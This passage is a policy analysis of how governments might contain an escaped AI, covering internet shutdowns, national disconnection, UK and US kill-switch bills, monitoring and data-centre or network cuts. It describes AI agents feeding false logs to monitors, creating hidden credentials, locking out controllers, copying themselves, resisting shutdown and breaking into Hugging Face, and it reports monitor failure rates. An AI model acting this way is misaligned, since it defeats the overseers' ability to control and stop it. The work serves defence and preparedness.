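Whichever method a government used, a shutdown would at best contain the AI, as Vermeer stresses, because its weights and software are stored on the machines themselves. An isolated copy would keep control of any equipment it controlled locally until someone found and deleted the copy.

A few missed copies could undo the cleanup. If there were 10,000 copies and inspectors found 99.9% of them, 10 would remain. After the internet came back, those 10 could grow back to 10,000 in about 22 hours at the growth rate in the example, if nobody had fixed the weaknesses they used to spread. Whoever decided when to reconnect could not be certain that the last copy was gone.

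The people removing the AI would also have to work without the internet. Security teams normally use it to distribute detection software, log in to distant machines and compare findings with colleagues abroad. During a shutdown they might have to travel to each site with the software on a disk. Other emergencies would compete for their attention because, according to Vermeer, industrial control systems, finance, public safety and military functions also depend on the internet.

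An allowlist could keep responders online, as Iran's privileged connections did for its officials. But Iran could do this because one state company runs most of its international gateway, and no organisation has similar control worldwide. An allowlist would also be an obvious target, because an AI that broke into one approved machine could use its connection.

### Electromagnetic pulse and counter-AI software

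Vermeer's second option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI depends on. Unlike an internet shutdown, this might destroy some of the machines the AI runs on. But nobody knows how much damage a pulse would do to real equipment, and a windowless building with metal siding would weaken it about tenfold. Data centres may be better protected than most buildings. In his example, covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. These could cripple the power grids that people need to survive and to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike. He doubts this option is viable.

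The third option is to release software that fights the AI. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the AI needs. Another, a "hunter/killer" AI, would search for copies of the rogue AI and remove them. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. However, a hunter independent enough to win might itself escape control, and tight restrictions might cause it to lose. He thinks software is more likely to work than the other options, but calls it highly speculative.

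He suggests using both options, first the software and then a shutdown to limit whatever the software missed. The software would have to go first because it would need the internet to reach infected machines. If a government cut connections too early, it would stop the software as well as the AI, but if it waited too long, the AI could spread to more machines.

### What the paper concludes

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be a reliable answer to a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide. His conclusion is well supported for internet shutdowns, and newer evidence mostly strengthens it. There are more cables than when he wrote, the large cloud companies depend less on the backbone than he assumes, and Virginia is less central than the estimate he cites suggests. The lower counts of networks and exchange points make a shutdown slightly easier, but not by enough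 to change the conclusion.

This conclusion covers only what one government could do alone and in a hurry. It doesn't show that narrower measures would fail, because he didn't test them. It also doesn't rule out a coordinated response, and he recommends that governments plan one before any crisis so that local, regional and national authorities can act quickly together. Preparation would reduce some of the obstacles he describes. For instance, agreements with Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan could settle in advance what the three foreign root operators would do.

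He also concludes that prevention is especially important, since there may be no good remedy once such an AI has spread. This is reasonable, but he doesn't compare ways of preventing it, so the paper gives little guidance on which to prioritize.

Preparing for a global shutdown would be much more controversial than preparing to respond to a rogue AI in general. Vermeer writes that quick physical disconnection probably isn't feasible without significantly restructuring the internet's infrastructure. National off-switches can be misused or hijacked, and that restructuring would extend those risks to the whole internet. A rogue AI that broke into the controls could use them to cut off the people trying to stop it.

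## Could one country protect itself by disconnecting?

No government can shut down the global internet on its own, but many can cut off their own country. A government might do this to keep out a rogue AI that is spreading abroad, or to keep in one that has escaped from a company at home. The order to the gateway companies would be much the same in both cases, but the cut would protect different people and fail in different ways.

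### Keeping a foreign AI out

Disconnection would make it much harder for a rogue AI abroad to send its weights into the country, break into machines there, move money through domestic banks or talk to residents. It would also disable any program in the country that takes instructions from a model running abroad.

Disconnecting would do nothing about copies of an AI that had arrived before the cut. If the government left the domestic network running, those copies could keep spreading over it. A domestic network like Iran's lets a country stay disconnected for longer, but it also gives an AI inside the country more machines to reach.

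Copies of a rogue AI might already be running inside the country, because companies often run the same model in data centres in several countries. If the model went rogue because of something it learned in training, the local copies may have the same fault, and disconnecting the country would not remove them.

Satellite links are another gap, because a single smuggled dish could be enough to bring in an AI model. At 10 megabits a second, a 100-gigabyte model would download in 22 hours. A person could also carry the model over the border on a drive, though the AI would have to find someone willing to help.

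The worst harm might reach the country by means other than the network. An AI that controlled companies, factories or weapons abroad could stop selling the country medicine, take the money its banks hold overseas, or attack it with drones. Disconnection wouldn't help with any of these, and might make it harder to find out what was happening.

### Keeping a domestic AI in

If every copy of the AI is still inside the country, a cut could stop it from copying itself abroad and separate it from foreign money and machines. It would not stop copies that had already left, and satellite links could still let the AI reach networks abroad.

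Disconnecting would also leave the AI inside the country, where it could still reach hospitals and power stations over the domestic network. Other countries would get most of the protection. Under the Brookings formula, disconnection would cost the hypothetical $400 billion economy used earlier about $55 million a day, and a government might reasonably hesitate to pay that mainly for its neighbours' benefit.

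The country would usually also have a better option than disconnecting, because its police and regulators could order the data centre running the AI to switch off. That would not work if nobody knew which machines the AI was on, or if there were too many to reach in time.

### How soon the cut would have to come

A simple model shows how little time a government might have to disconnect. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how often a rogue AI would cross a border.

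If copies cross at random, at an average rate *r*, and the government completes the cut after a delay *T*, the chance that none crosses before the cut is e^(−*rT*). *T* is measured from when the first copy could have crossed, which may be long before anyone notices. To derive the formula, we divide *T* into *n* very short intervals, each with a chance *rT/n* of a crossing. The chance of no crossing in any of them is (1 − *rT/n*)*ⁿ*, which approaches e^(−*rT*) as the intervals get shorter.

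*T* has to be about 0.69/*r* for an even chance that nothing has crossed. That is about 21 minutes at two crossings an hour, or about 17 hours at one a day. A government that wanted a 90% chance would have only three minutes at the higher rate and two and a half hours at the lower.

The delay includes noticing the AI, working out what it is, deciding to disconnect and carrying out the order. The table shows the chance that no copy has crossed after four different delays. The first two delays are how long Egypt took in 2011 and Iran took in January 2026 only to carry out the order.

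| Delay | Two crossings an hour | One a day | One a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes (Egypt's cut) | 37% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 2¼ hours (Iran's cut) | 1% | 91% | Over 99% |
| 3 days | Almost 0% | 5% | 90% |
| 7 days | Almost 0% | 0.1% | 79% |

The case for disconnecting depends heavily on how often the AI would cross the border, which nobody knows. At two crossings an hour, even Egypt's government would probably have been too late if it had started the moment the AI got loose, but a government could deliberate for a week and still have a good chance if the AI crossed only once a month.

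The crossing rate would probably rise, because more copies abroad would mean more attempts. If it started at one a day and doubled daily, the chance of at least one crossing would reach 50% after about 14 hours, compared with 17 at a constant rate of one a day. The expected number of crossings in the first week would be about 180 instead of seven.

Other assumptions make the model too pessimistic. A copy that crosses still has to find a suitable machine and stay hidden. If only one in ten managed this, a government facing two crossings an hour would have about three and a half hours instead of 21 minutes. The model also treats one copy inside the country as complete failure, but three copies are much easier to hunt down than 3,000. A country with few powerful data centres might see very few successful crossings, because a large AI model would have almost nowhere to run. However, an AI could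 still attack such a country from abroad.

The model also assumes that crossings stop once the cut is complete. If 1% of them continued, an original rate of two an hour would fall to one every 50 hours, and there would be a 50% chance of another crossing within about 35 hours. If the original rate were one a day, the chance would take more than two months to reach 50%.

### Noticing the AI and deciding what to do

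The incidents of July 2026 suggest that noticing a malicious AI could take days. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged messages and files for several days before anyone noticed. These agents don't seem to have been trying to disappear for good, and an AI that was trying to might take longer to find. But developers may have become more watchful since then.

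*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), gives some reasons to expect slow detection. Detection relies on tests before release and on monitoring by the developers themselves, with little independent checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Detection is harder still for openly available models, because people can modify and run them where nobody is watching. The report warns that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

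A government trying to keep out a foreign AI may know little about it. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had given its Claude Mythos 5.1 model only to vetted American organisations and withheld it from the British government's testing institute. If that model had escaped, British officials would have had to rely on Anthropic or the US government to tell them what it could do.

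Officials would then have to agree that they were facing an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so ministers and advisers would have to argue about the threshold while copies might be crossing the border.

RAND also ran an exercise on this kind of decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. The groups had 50 participants in total, including 17 current or former US officials; the rest were researchers and analysts. In each two-hour session, they played members of the National Security Council, which advises the president.

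The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are now spreading through systems worldwide and taking over factories.

At one crossing a day, a week's delay would leave about one chance in a thousand that the country was still clear. But the designers wrote that week into the script, so it doesn't show how long it would take to identify the attacker. The players' plans are more informative, because they depended on whom the players blamed. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should prepare to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted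 to work closely with China to lock down networks, but they didn't think the United States could do both.

This gives officials a strong reason to wait until they know, but waiting makes them more likely to act too late. At one crossing a day, a government that cut its links after six hours would have a 78% chance of acting in time. If it waited until the 24-hour mark for better evidence, the chance would be 37%.

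The players looked for responses that make sense whoever is to blame. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. National disconnection isn't among the examples in the report. The players in all four runs also doubted whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of its robots, vehicles and industrial controls. That is a different measure from national disconnection, but it has the same problem of many private owners.

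In four short role-plays of an AI emergency, people with relevant experience spent much of their time on who had caused it. We can't predict from this what a real government would do, but it is a bad sign for any plan that has to work within 21 minutes.

### Could warning signs buy time?

A government could decide sooner if it had been watching a threat develop. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies to AI a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. It lists seven indicators to track: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. Unauthorised acquisition of resources is probably the most useful indicator for deciding whether to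 disconnect, because it includes copying data out and gaining unapproved access.

The paper also proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has seen any indicators. At level 1, they have appeared only in research, and at level 2 there are isolated incidents in real use. At level 3, the incidents form a consistent pattern. At level 4, there are widespread incidents, concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has fundamentally failed and few options for containment remain.

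A government that waited for level 5 would disconnect just when containment had become unlikely to work. Disconnecting at level 2 or 3 would leave more time, but cutting off a country because of isolated incidents, or even a pattern of them, would be very hard to justify. The paper reports that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, research or real deployments, so a government that acted on the first sign would already have wrongly disconnected.

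Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually, which gives people more time to prepare but also gives copies more time to cross into a country. If copies cross an average of once a month, the chance that none has arrived after six months is about 0.2%. National disconnection might therefore fail in a slow emergency as surely as in a fast one, because no single day would seem bad enough for a government to order it.

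### The British debate of September 2026

Britain's Parliament has considered a power to shut down AI in an emergency. It would have left the internet running, although the press called it a "kill switch". Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the first version, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs and the campaign group ControlAI supported it.

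*Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026) would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that data centres use or deploy. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk here means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life.

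Data-centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister, and hold regular exercises. After a shutdown they would have to report on what happened and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. The minister would have seven days to explain the order to Parliament. If officials stepped in because they believed an operator was disobeying, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel their action or award compensation.

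The text's definitions might not cover a stolen model running secretly on a rented machine. They cover AI systems that someone has made available to many people in the United Kingdom or to providers of essential services. An order against the stolen model might therefore be open to challenge.

In September 2026 Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords. He called it "a necessary emergency kill switch" and said ministers lacked a clear legal power to order such a shutdown. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that his version also covered AI systems and data centres. According to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, he stressed ministers would use it only as a last resort.

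The UK's Communications Act lets ministers suspend networks and services, but it wasn't written for AI models. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act could probably cover a data centre, but the government would have to draft them during the crisis, and operators might not have the equipment to comply.

The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government said it was still exploring narrower measures, which would have to be proportionate.

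The government's answer is a good objection to using the power to keep out a foreign AI, but a much weaker one to using it to contain a domestic AI, which is a large part of what the supporters wanted. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, had argued that the earlier version would help if someone used British data centres to launch attacks, or if a company was developing a dangerous AI in Britain. Shutting down a British data centre could stop a copy running there, whatever happened abroad.

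A related objection is that a domestic switch would do little to protect Britain from AI built abroad. The title of Hale (2026) summarises the argument with a quotation, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, and the full headline adds that these systems would be "created in the US". If an AI far more capable than people took control of the world's largest economy, it would affect Britain through trade, finance and military power even if no copy ever ran there.

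This argument is persuasive for an AI that powerful, and it counts against disconnecting the whole country as well as against switching off data centres. It applies less to weaker systems. A domestic switch might stop an AI that could cripple a few power companies but not take over a country, and that kind of emergency seems likely to come first.

Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, supported the power but said it solved only half the problem. He argued that relying on foreign technology had given other countries the ability to switch off British infrastructure. Boost's company would gain from a move to British suppliers, but he is right that a British minister can't order a data centre in Virginia to close.

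### What the bill does now

The government announced on 12 October that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later, the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says further regulations will follow.

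Elle Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) describes a new clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If foreign companies complied, these inspections and tests could help the government recognise a foreign AI sooner, but they wouldn't stop the AI.

By late November the bill was back in the Commons. *Cyber security*, an opinion piece by Miller, whose company monitors its own AI agents, says the new AI clause lets the government gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Miller thinks this is too little, because companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

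The bill may still give ministers a way to cut off a dangerous supplier. Government proposals in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister give orders to organisations that provide essential services, such as hospitals and power companies. If a supplier's product posed a risk to national security, the minister could order them to stop using it, disable it or remove it. The proposals contain no wording specific to AI, but they look broad enough to cover an AI service, including one based abroad. If they do, the government rejected a general switch for AI while proposing a power to make essential services stop using particular AI products.

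The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026, when ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called it upcoming. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by a software company executive, says of the shutdown power that "the proposal is gone".

### Who could stay disconnected for weeks?

A cut meant to keep a foreign AI out would have to last until the danger abroad had passed, which could take a long time. In the earlier example of a partly successful clean-up, the number of copies fell by about 1% a day. At that rate, going from 1,000 copies to one would take almost two years. Even at 10% a day it would take more than nine weeks.

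North Korea could easily disconnect from the global internet. Iran lasted 88 days, but this greatly harmed its people. Russia hasn't yet shown that it can last a week. China might do better than Iran or Russia, since its people already use Chinese services for most things.

The United States hosts much of the software that other countries use, so it could probably keep more services running after disconnecting than most democracies could. But it has so many companies with foreign connections that it would struggle to disconnect quickly. Several of the leading AI developers are also based there, so its government might be more likely to have to keep an AI inside the country.

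Britain and many other European countries would probably find several weeks of disconnection very hard. ITPro cites a survey by Proton, a Swiss company that sells alternatives to American services, in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services they relied on. That doesn't show how dependent they are, and Proton has a commercial interest in the result. The TechRadar article gives a better reason for doubt, which is that an application in a Frankfurt data centre may still need a model, a login system or monitoring software in another country. A government could therefore count the servers on its territory and still not know which would work after a cut. The obvious test would be to disconnect for a day, as Russia has done in some regions, but few elected governments would want to try it.

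### A short cut to protect hospitals and power grids

Supporters can reply that a country doesn't have to stay disconnected until the danger is over. A cut of a few hours might give hospitals and power companies time to fix the weakness an AI was using, take their control systems off the network, and switch to manual operation.

Suppose a power company needs 12 hours to do this, and successful attacks from abroad average one a day. If the company stays connected during that time, the chance that an attack succeeds before the work is done is about 39%. If a national cut blocks nine attacks in ten, the chance falls to about 5%. This is a much easier job than the one in the first model, because the cut doesn't have to be complete or keep every copy out of the country.

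Disconnecting would help less if copies of the attacking software were already inside the country, since they could spread the attack over the domestic network. Hospitals would lose some of the connections they use to treat patients, and engineers might not be able to download the fix they needed. A government would have to warn essential services first, which takes time, or accept that some would fail when the links went down.

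In many cases the organisation under attack could disconnect itself. In late November 2026 a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that services were taken offline as a precaution while payments continued. The prime minister said the attack appeared to have used AI tools, though IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) notes that this wasn't a completed forensic finding. Some claimants couldn't attend appointments or update their details, but Britain didn't have to disconnect from the internet to protect their pensions.

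Disconnecting works only if the people in charge know what to disconnect and can keep the essential part running without the rest. The players in RAND's exercise wanted a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, but they didn't have one, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. A government in the same position might cut off the whole country because it couldn't tell which parts mattered most.

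## Would narrower switches do better?

A government that knows where a rogue AI is running may not need to disconnect the country. The developer could stop the model, the data centre could switch off the machines, or carriers could cut the network links to a single building. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) arranges measures like these in six steps, ending with the least precise and most costly. The paper, written for the Climate Solutions Lab at Brown University, covers only what US authorities could do within the United States.

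| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud company | The AI has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
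| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Carriers, exchange points, colocation operator | Officials must reach many private companies, and their legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut grid power | Power company, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

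In their worked example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a colocation data centre, where many companies rent space in one building. Over several weeks the adapted agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. It also creates extra credentials under the firm's billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. The developer can't stop the agent, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted version or the machines. By this point the first three steps have failed.

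Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous AI, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilisation. They also assume the agent can't quickly move elsewhere, and concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work against one that can set itself up on other machines before anyone issues an order.

The firm is the least convincing part of the example. Since it rents the machines, it could presumably stop the break-ins itself once the victims traced them to it. The later steps matter only if the firm refuses, can't be reached, or still believes the false logs.

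Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could make every early safeguard fail at once, by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown and breaking into the systems that would carry it out. The chance of this could therefore be higher than the 1 in 10,000 expected if four safeguards each failed independently one time in ten. Agents in tests have so far shown signs of getting past the first two steps. They may be able to evade monitoring, and they have used credentials their operators didn't know about.

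### Noticing the AI and cutting off its accounts

OpenAI overhauled its emergency procedures after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios, an AI monitor now reads an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This default is sensible because the agent stops even if staff can't agree on what it is doing.

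OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is the company's own judgement, and warning signs are easier to recognise in hindsight.

The company's eventual goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Software could act within seconds, but it would also act on false alarms. Suppose one agent run in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches half of the dangerous runs but wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000. In a million runs, it would catch 50 dangerous ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms. That may be acceptable if each alarm stops only one agent, but it would be intolerable if each switched off a model that hospitals were using. A fully automatic switch therefore probably suits small interruptions best.

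Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 includes test results for the company's own monitoring. Anthropic tested the monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. Axios reports that the monitor never caught half of the attacks and caught only eight of them every time. The other 12 must have been caught between one and nine times each, so the average detection rate on a single attempt was between 23% and 47%. The higher figure of 50% seems to count an attack as caught if the monitor noticed it even once in ten tests, but a real attack might happen only once.

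METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. Anthropic has patched some of them.

Lawmakers have proposed several ways to help the government learn about problems sooner. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require developers to report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) mentions a separate proposal for independent security audits of the most powerful models. A seven-day deadline is reasonable for learning from an accident but far too long for containing an AI that is copying itself.

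Once somebody notices a dangerous agent, the next step is to revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it use other systems. Salesforce's "Agent Kill Switch" works this way, and the company says the revocation holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But an operator can only revoke credentials it knows about, and the agent in the Brown example had made its own.

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, is mainly about these two steps. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding and controlling AI agents. Organisations following them would keep a continuously updated list of every agent on their systems, verify who built and runs each one, watch the agents in real time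 and be able to withdraw their access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The standards would be guidance for other organisations.

The sponsors don't describe any power for officials to order a shutdown, so the bill has no emergency trigger or appeal process. A rogue agent wouldn't add itself to anyone's list, but a hospital with a complete list of its legitimate agents could more easily spot an unfamiliar one.

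Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, were introducing the bill on 3 September. Gottheimer's office gives the date as 9 September. The bill's supporters include Infoblox and GoDaddy, which sell DNS services. An Infoblox executive praised the bill for promoting DNS-based ways to discover agents, which might also bring the company business.

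### Ordering a developer to stop its model

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government direct power over the third step. Lieu, a Democrat, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917 (US House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026). Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports the bill because he believes companies should never deploy an advanced model without a reliable way to turn it off (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*).

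The secretary of homeland security would issue the order, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Under the US House of Representatives text, any of these would count:

- The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
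- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its weights.

The last of these is very broad, since a harmless malfunction could look like the pursuit of an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is the requirement that the order be proportionate to the incident. Officials might only need to order a company to block one account or one pattern of use, rather than stop the whole model.

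The company would have to obey as soon as practicable, notify users where possible, and preserve the model's weights and records. Keeping the weights would let investigators find out what went wrong, but the order wouldn't destroy the AI. Officials would then check that the company had complied and report to Congress.

No judge would have to approve an order in advance. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but it would have to keep obeying in the meantime. If the secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would be denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The text doesn't include an expiry date for orders, a safeguard that even the 2010 cybersecurity bill had.

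A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. The maximum fine would be about 15 times daily revenue for a company at that threshold, but only about 15% of daily revenue for one earning $50 billion a year. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry a large company more.

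The bill would not reach the agent in the Brown example, because a mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the technology, and the developer couldn't carry out the order. The revenue test also uses the previous calendar year's revenue, so if officials applied it model by model, it might not cover a new model. The secretary could fix both gaps by rule, since the bill requires regular updates to its definitions.

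It's also unclear whether the bill would have covered the incident that inspired it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents left its controlled environment. The bill supports that argument by defining red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. However, it doesn't define "other structured testing".

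In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), an August interview published by his office, Ted Lieu called for Congress to finish the bill by the end of 2026. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* said the chance of any AI safety law passing before the November election might be remote. If this bill and the Stop Rogue AI Act don't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

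### What happened in June 2026

The US government has already restricted access to AI models without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu said the models were Mythos and Fable and that their cybersecurity abilities prompted the restrictions, according to the news site Arab48 (2026).

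This is good evidence that a government can get a commercial model taken offline when the developer is known, runs the model on known machines and complies. It is weak evidence that a government could shut down a rogue AI, because the government was worried about what the models could do and had not said that they were running outside their developer's control.

Export controls are also poorly suited to emergencies. They are usually meant to keep a technology from people abroad, so a company that can't reliably tell which of its users are foreign may have to cut off everyone, including domestic hospitals and security teams. An order that restricts who can use a model also doesn't necessarily require the developer to stop running it internally, where the Hugging Face attack began. The Kill Switch Act would work better because it lets officials order a company to stop inference altogether.

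### Objections to a switch for AI models

If officials switched off a widely used model without warning, every service that relied on it could fail. The Kill Switch Act therefore directs the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and suggests rules under which companies would slow a model down before stopping it, or move its users to a backup or an earlier version. Moving users to an earlier version should work well if the fault is new, but would work badly if that version had learned the same dangerous behaviour in training, or if customers had built software that worked only with the newer model.

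Attackers could also seize a switch and disable thousands of businesses, and a rogue AI might use it against the models helping to fight it. However, Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the bill wouldn't give Homeland Security direct access to developers' servers. Each company would carry out orders itself, so there would be no central control system to capture. An impostor could still send a company a false order, and the duty to act quickly would leave little time to check it. But the company could usually restart a model within hours of discovering the mistake, so the damage would be much less than from a false order to disconnect a country.

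The AI may also interfere with the switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* says that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. As with the experiments discussed earlier, the significance of this behaviour depends on how strongly the tests pushed the models towards it. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out its controllers. A switch that relied on those passwords would be useless. The obvious remedy is a separate control that the model can't reach over any network, such as a manual shutdown by someone at the data centre.

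None of this helps with copies beyond the developer's reach. Supporters can fairly reply that a switch doesn't have to stop every copy to be worth having, since it would still stop every agent that relies on a model on the developer's servers. For copies that carry their own weights, the government would have to move on to the next step.

### Closing the data centre

The operator of a data centre can turn off its machines whatever software they are running, but someone has to identify the right data centre first. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a rogue AI are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those that could have trained it.

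The operator may also refuse. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that companies don't like to shut off their revenue, and that AI companies have explained away earlier warning signs. This worry is reasonable for a developer whose main product is the model, but it seems weaker for a landlord with hundreds of tenants, which would lose one customer's rent but might face lawsuits from hospitals if it did nothing. The landlord may be more afraid that the tenant would sue if the accusation turned out to be wrong.

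A court order would protect the operator but would take time to get. Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route if companies won't act voluntarily. They also point out that current US proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI and include too little about how to carry out the decision. The rejected British amendment was better on this point because it would have required data centres to install the necessary equipment and hold exercises.

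### Cutting one building's network links

If the operator won't shut down the building, officials could try to cut off its internet connection. This would be an internet off-switch on a very small scale, with some of the same problems.

A large colocation building may have links to many carriers. Suppose it has ten carriers, and each independently has a 95% chance of obeying a disconnection order within the hour. The chance that all ten obey in time is about 60%. One missed link can be enough for the AI to escape, because a single link of ten gigabits a second could carry a one-terabyte model out of the building in 13 minutes. A national shutdown could miss the same link and still keep most people off the internet, but containing an AI may require cutting every link.

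The carriers would also have to act at nearly the same moment. If they disconnected one by one over an hour, the agent could notice the first cut and use the remaining time to send four copies over the last link. Egypt's carriers disconnected almost together in 2011, but their government could order all of them at once.

A simpler method is for a technician to unplug only one tenant in a colocation building, since the tenants' cables usually meet the carriers' cables in a shared room. But that technician works for the operator, and officials would have reached this step only because the operator had refused to act, couldn't be found or had been compromised. An operator that refused to shut down the whole building might still agree to unplug a few cables. Otherwise, officials can only turn to the carriers and exchange points.

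The legal basis for narrower switches is weak. Colgan and colleagues describe the available powers as ill-suited, untested or both. Section 706, for instance, allows the president to close wire links only in a war or under the threat of one, so it is poorly suited to disconnecting a single tenant in an office park. A law that let a judge order the disconnection of one named customer, binding every carrier in the building, would be much easier to defend than a national off-switch, because few people would lose their connection and the order could name them.

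Even a perfect cut would only contain the AI. In the Brown example, the agent could no longer send instructions to the hospitals it had broken into or collect their payments, but any hidden programs it had left in their systems would remain.

### Cutting the power

Colgan and colleagues call cutting the power "at best a weak backstop". They found that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly.

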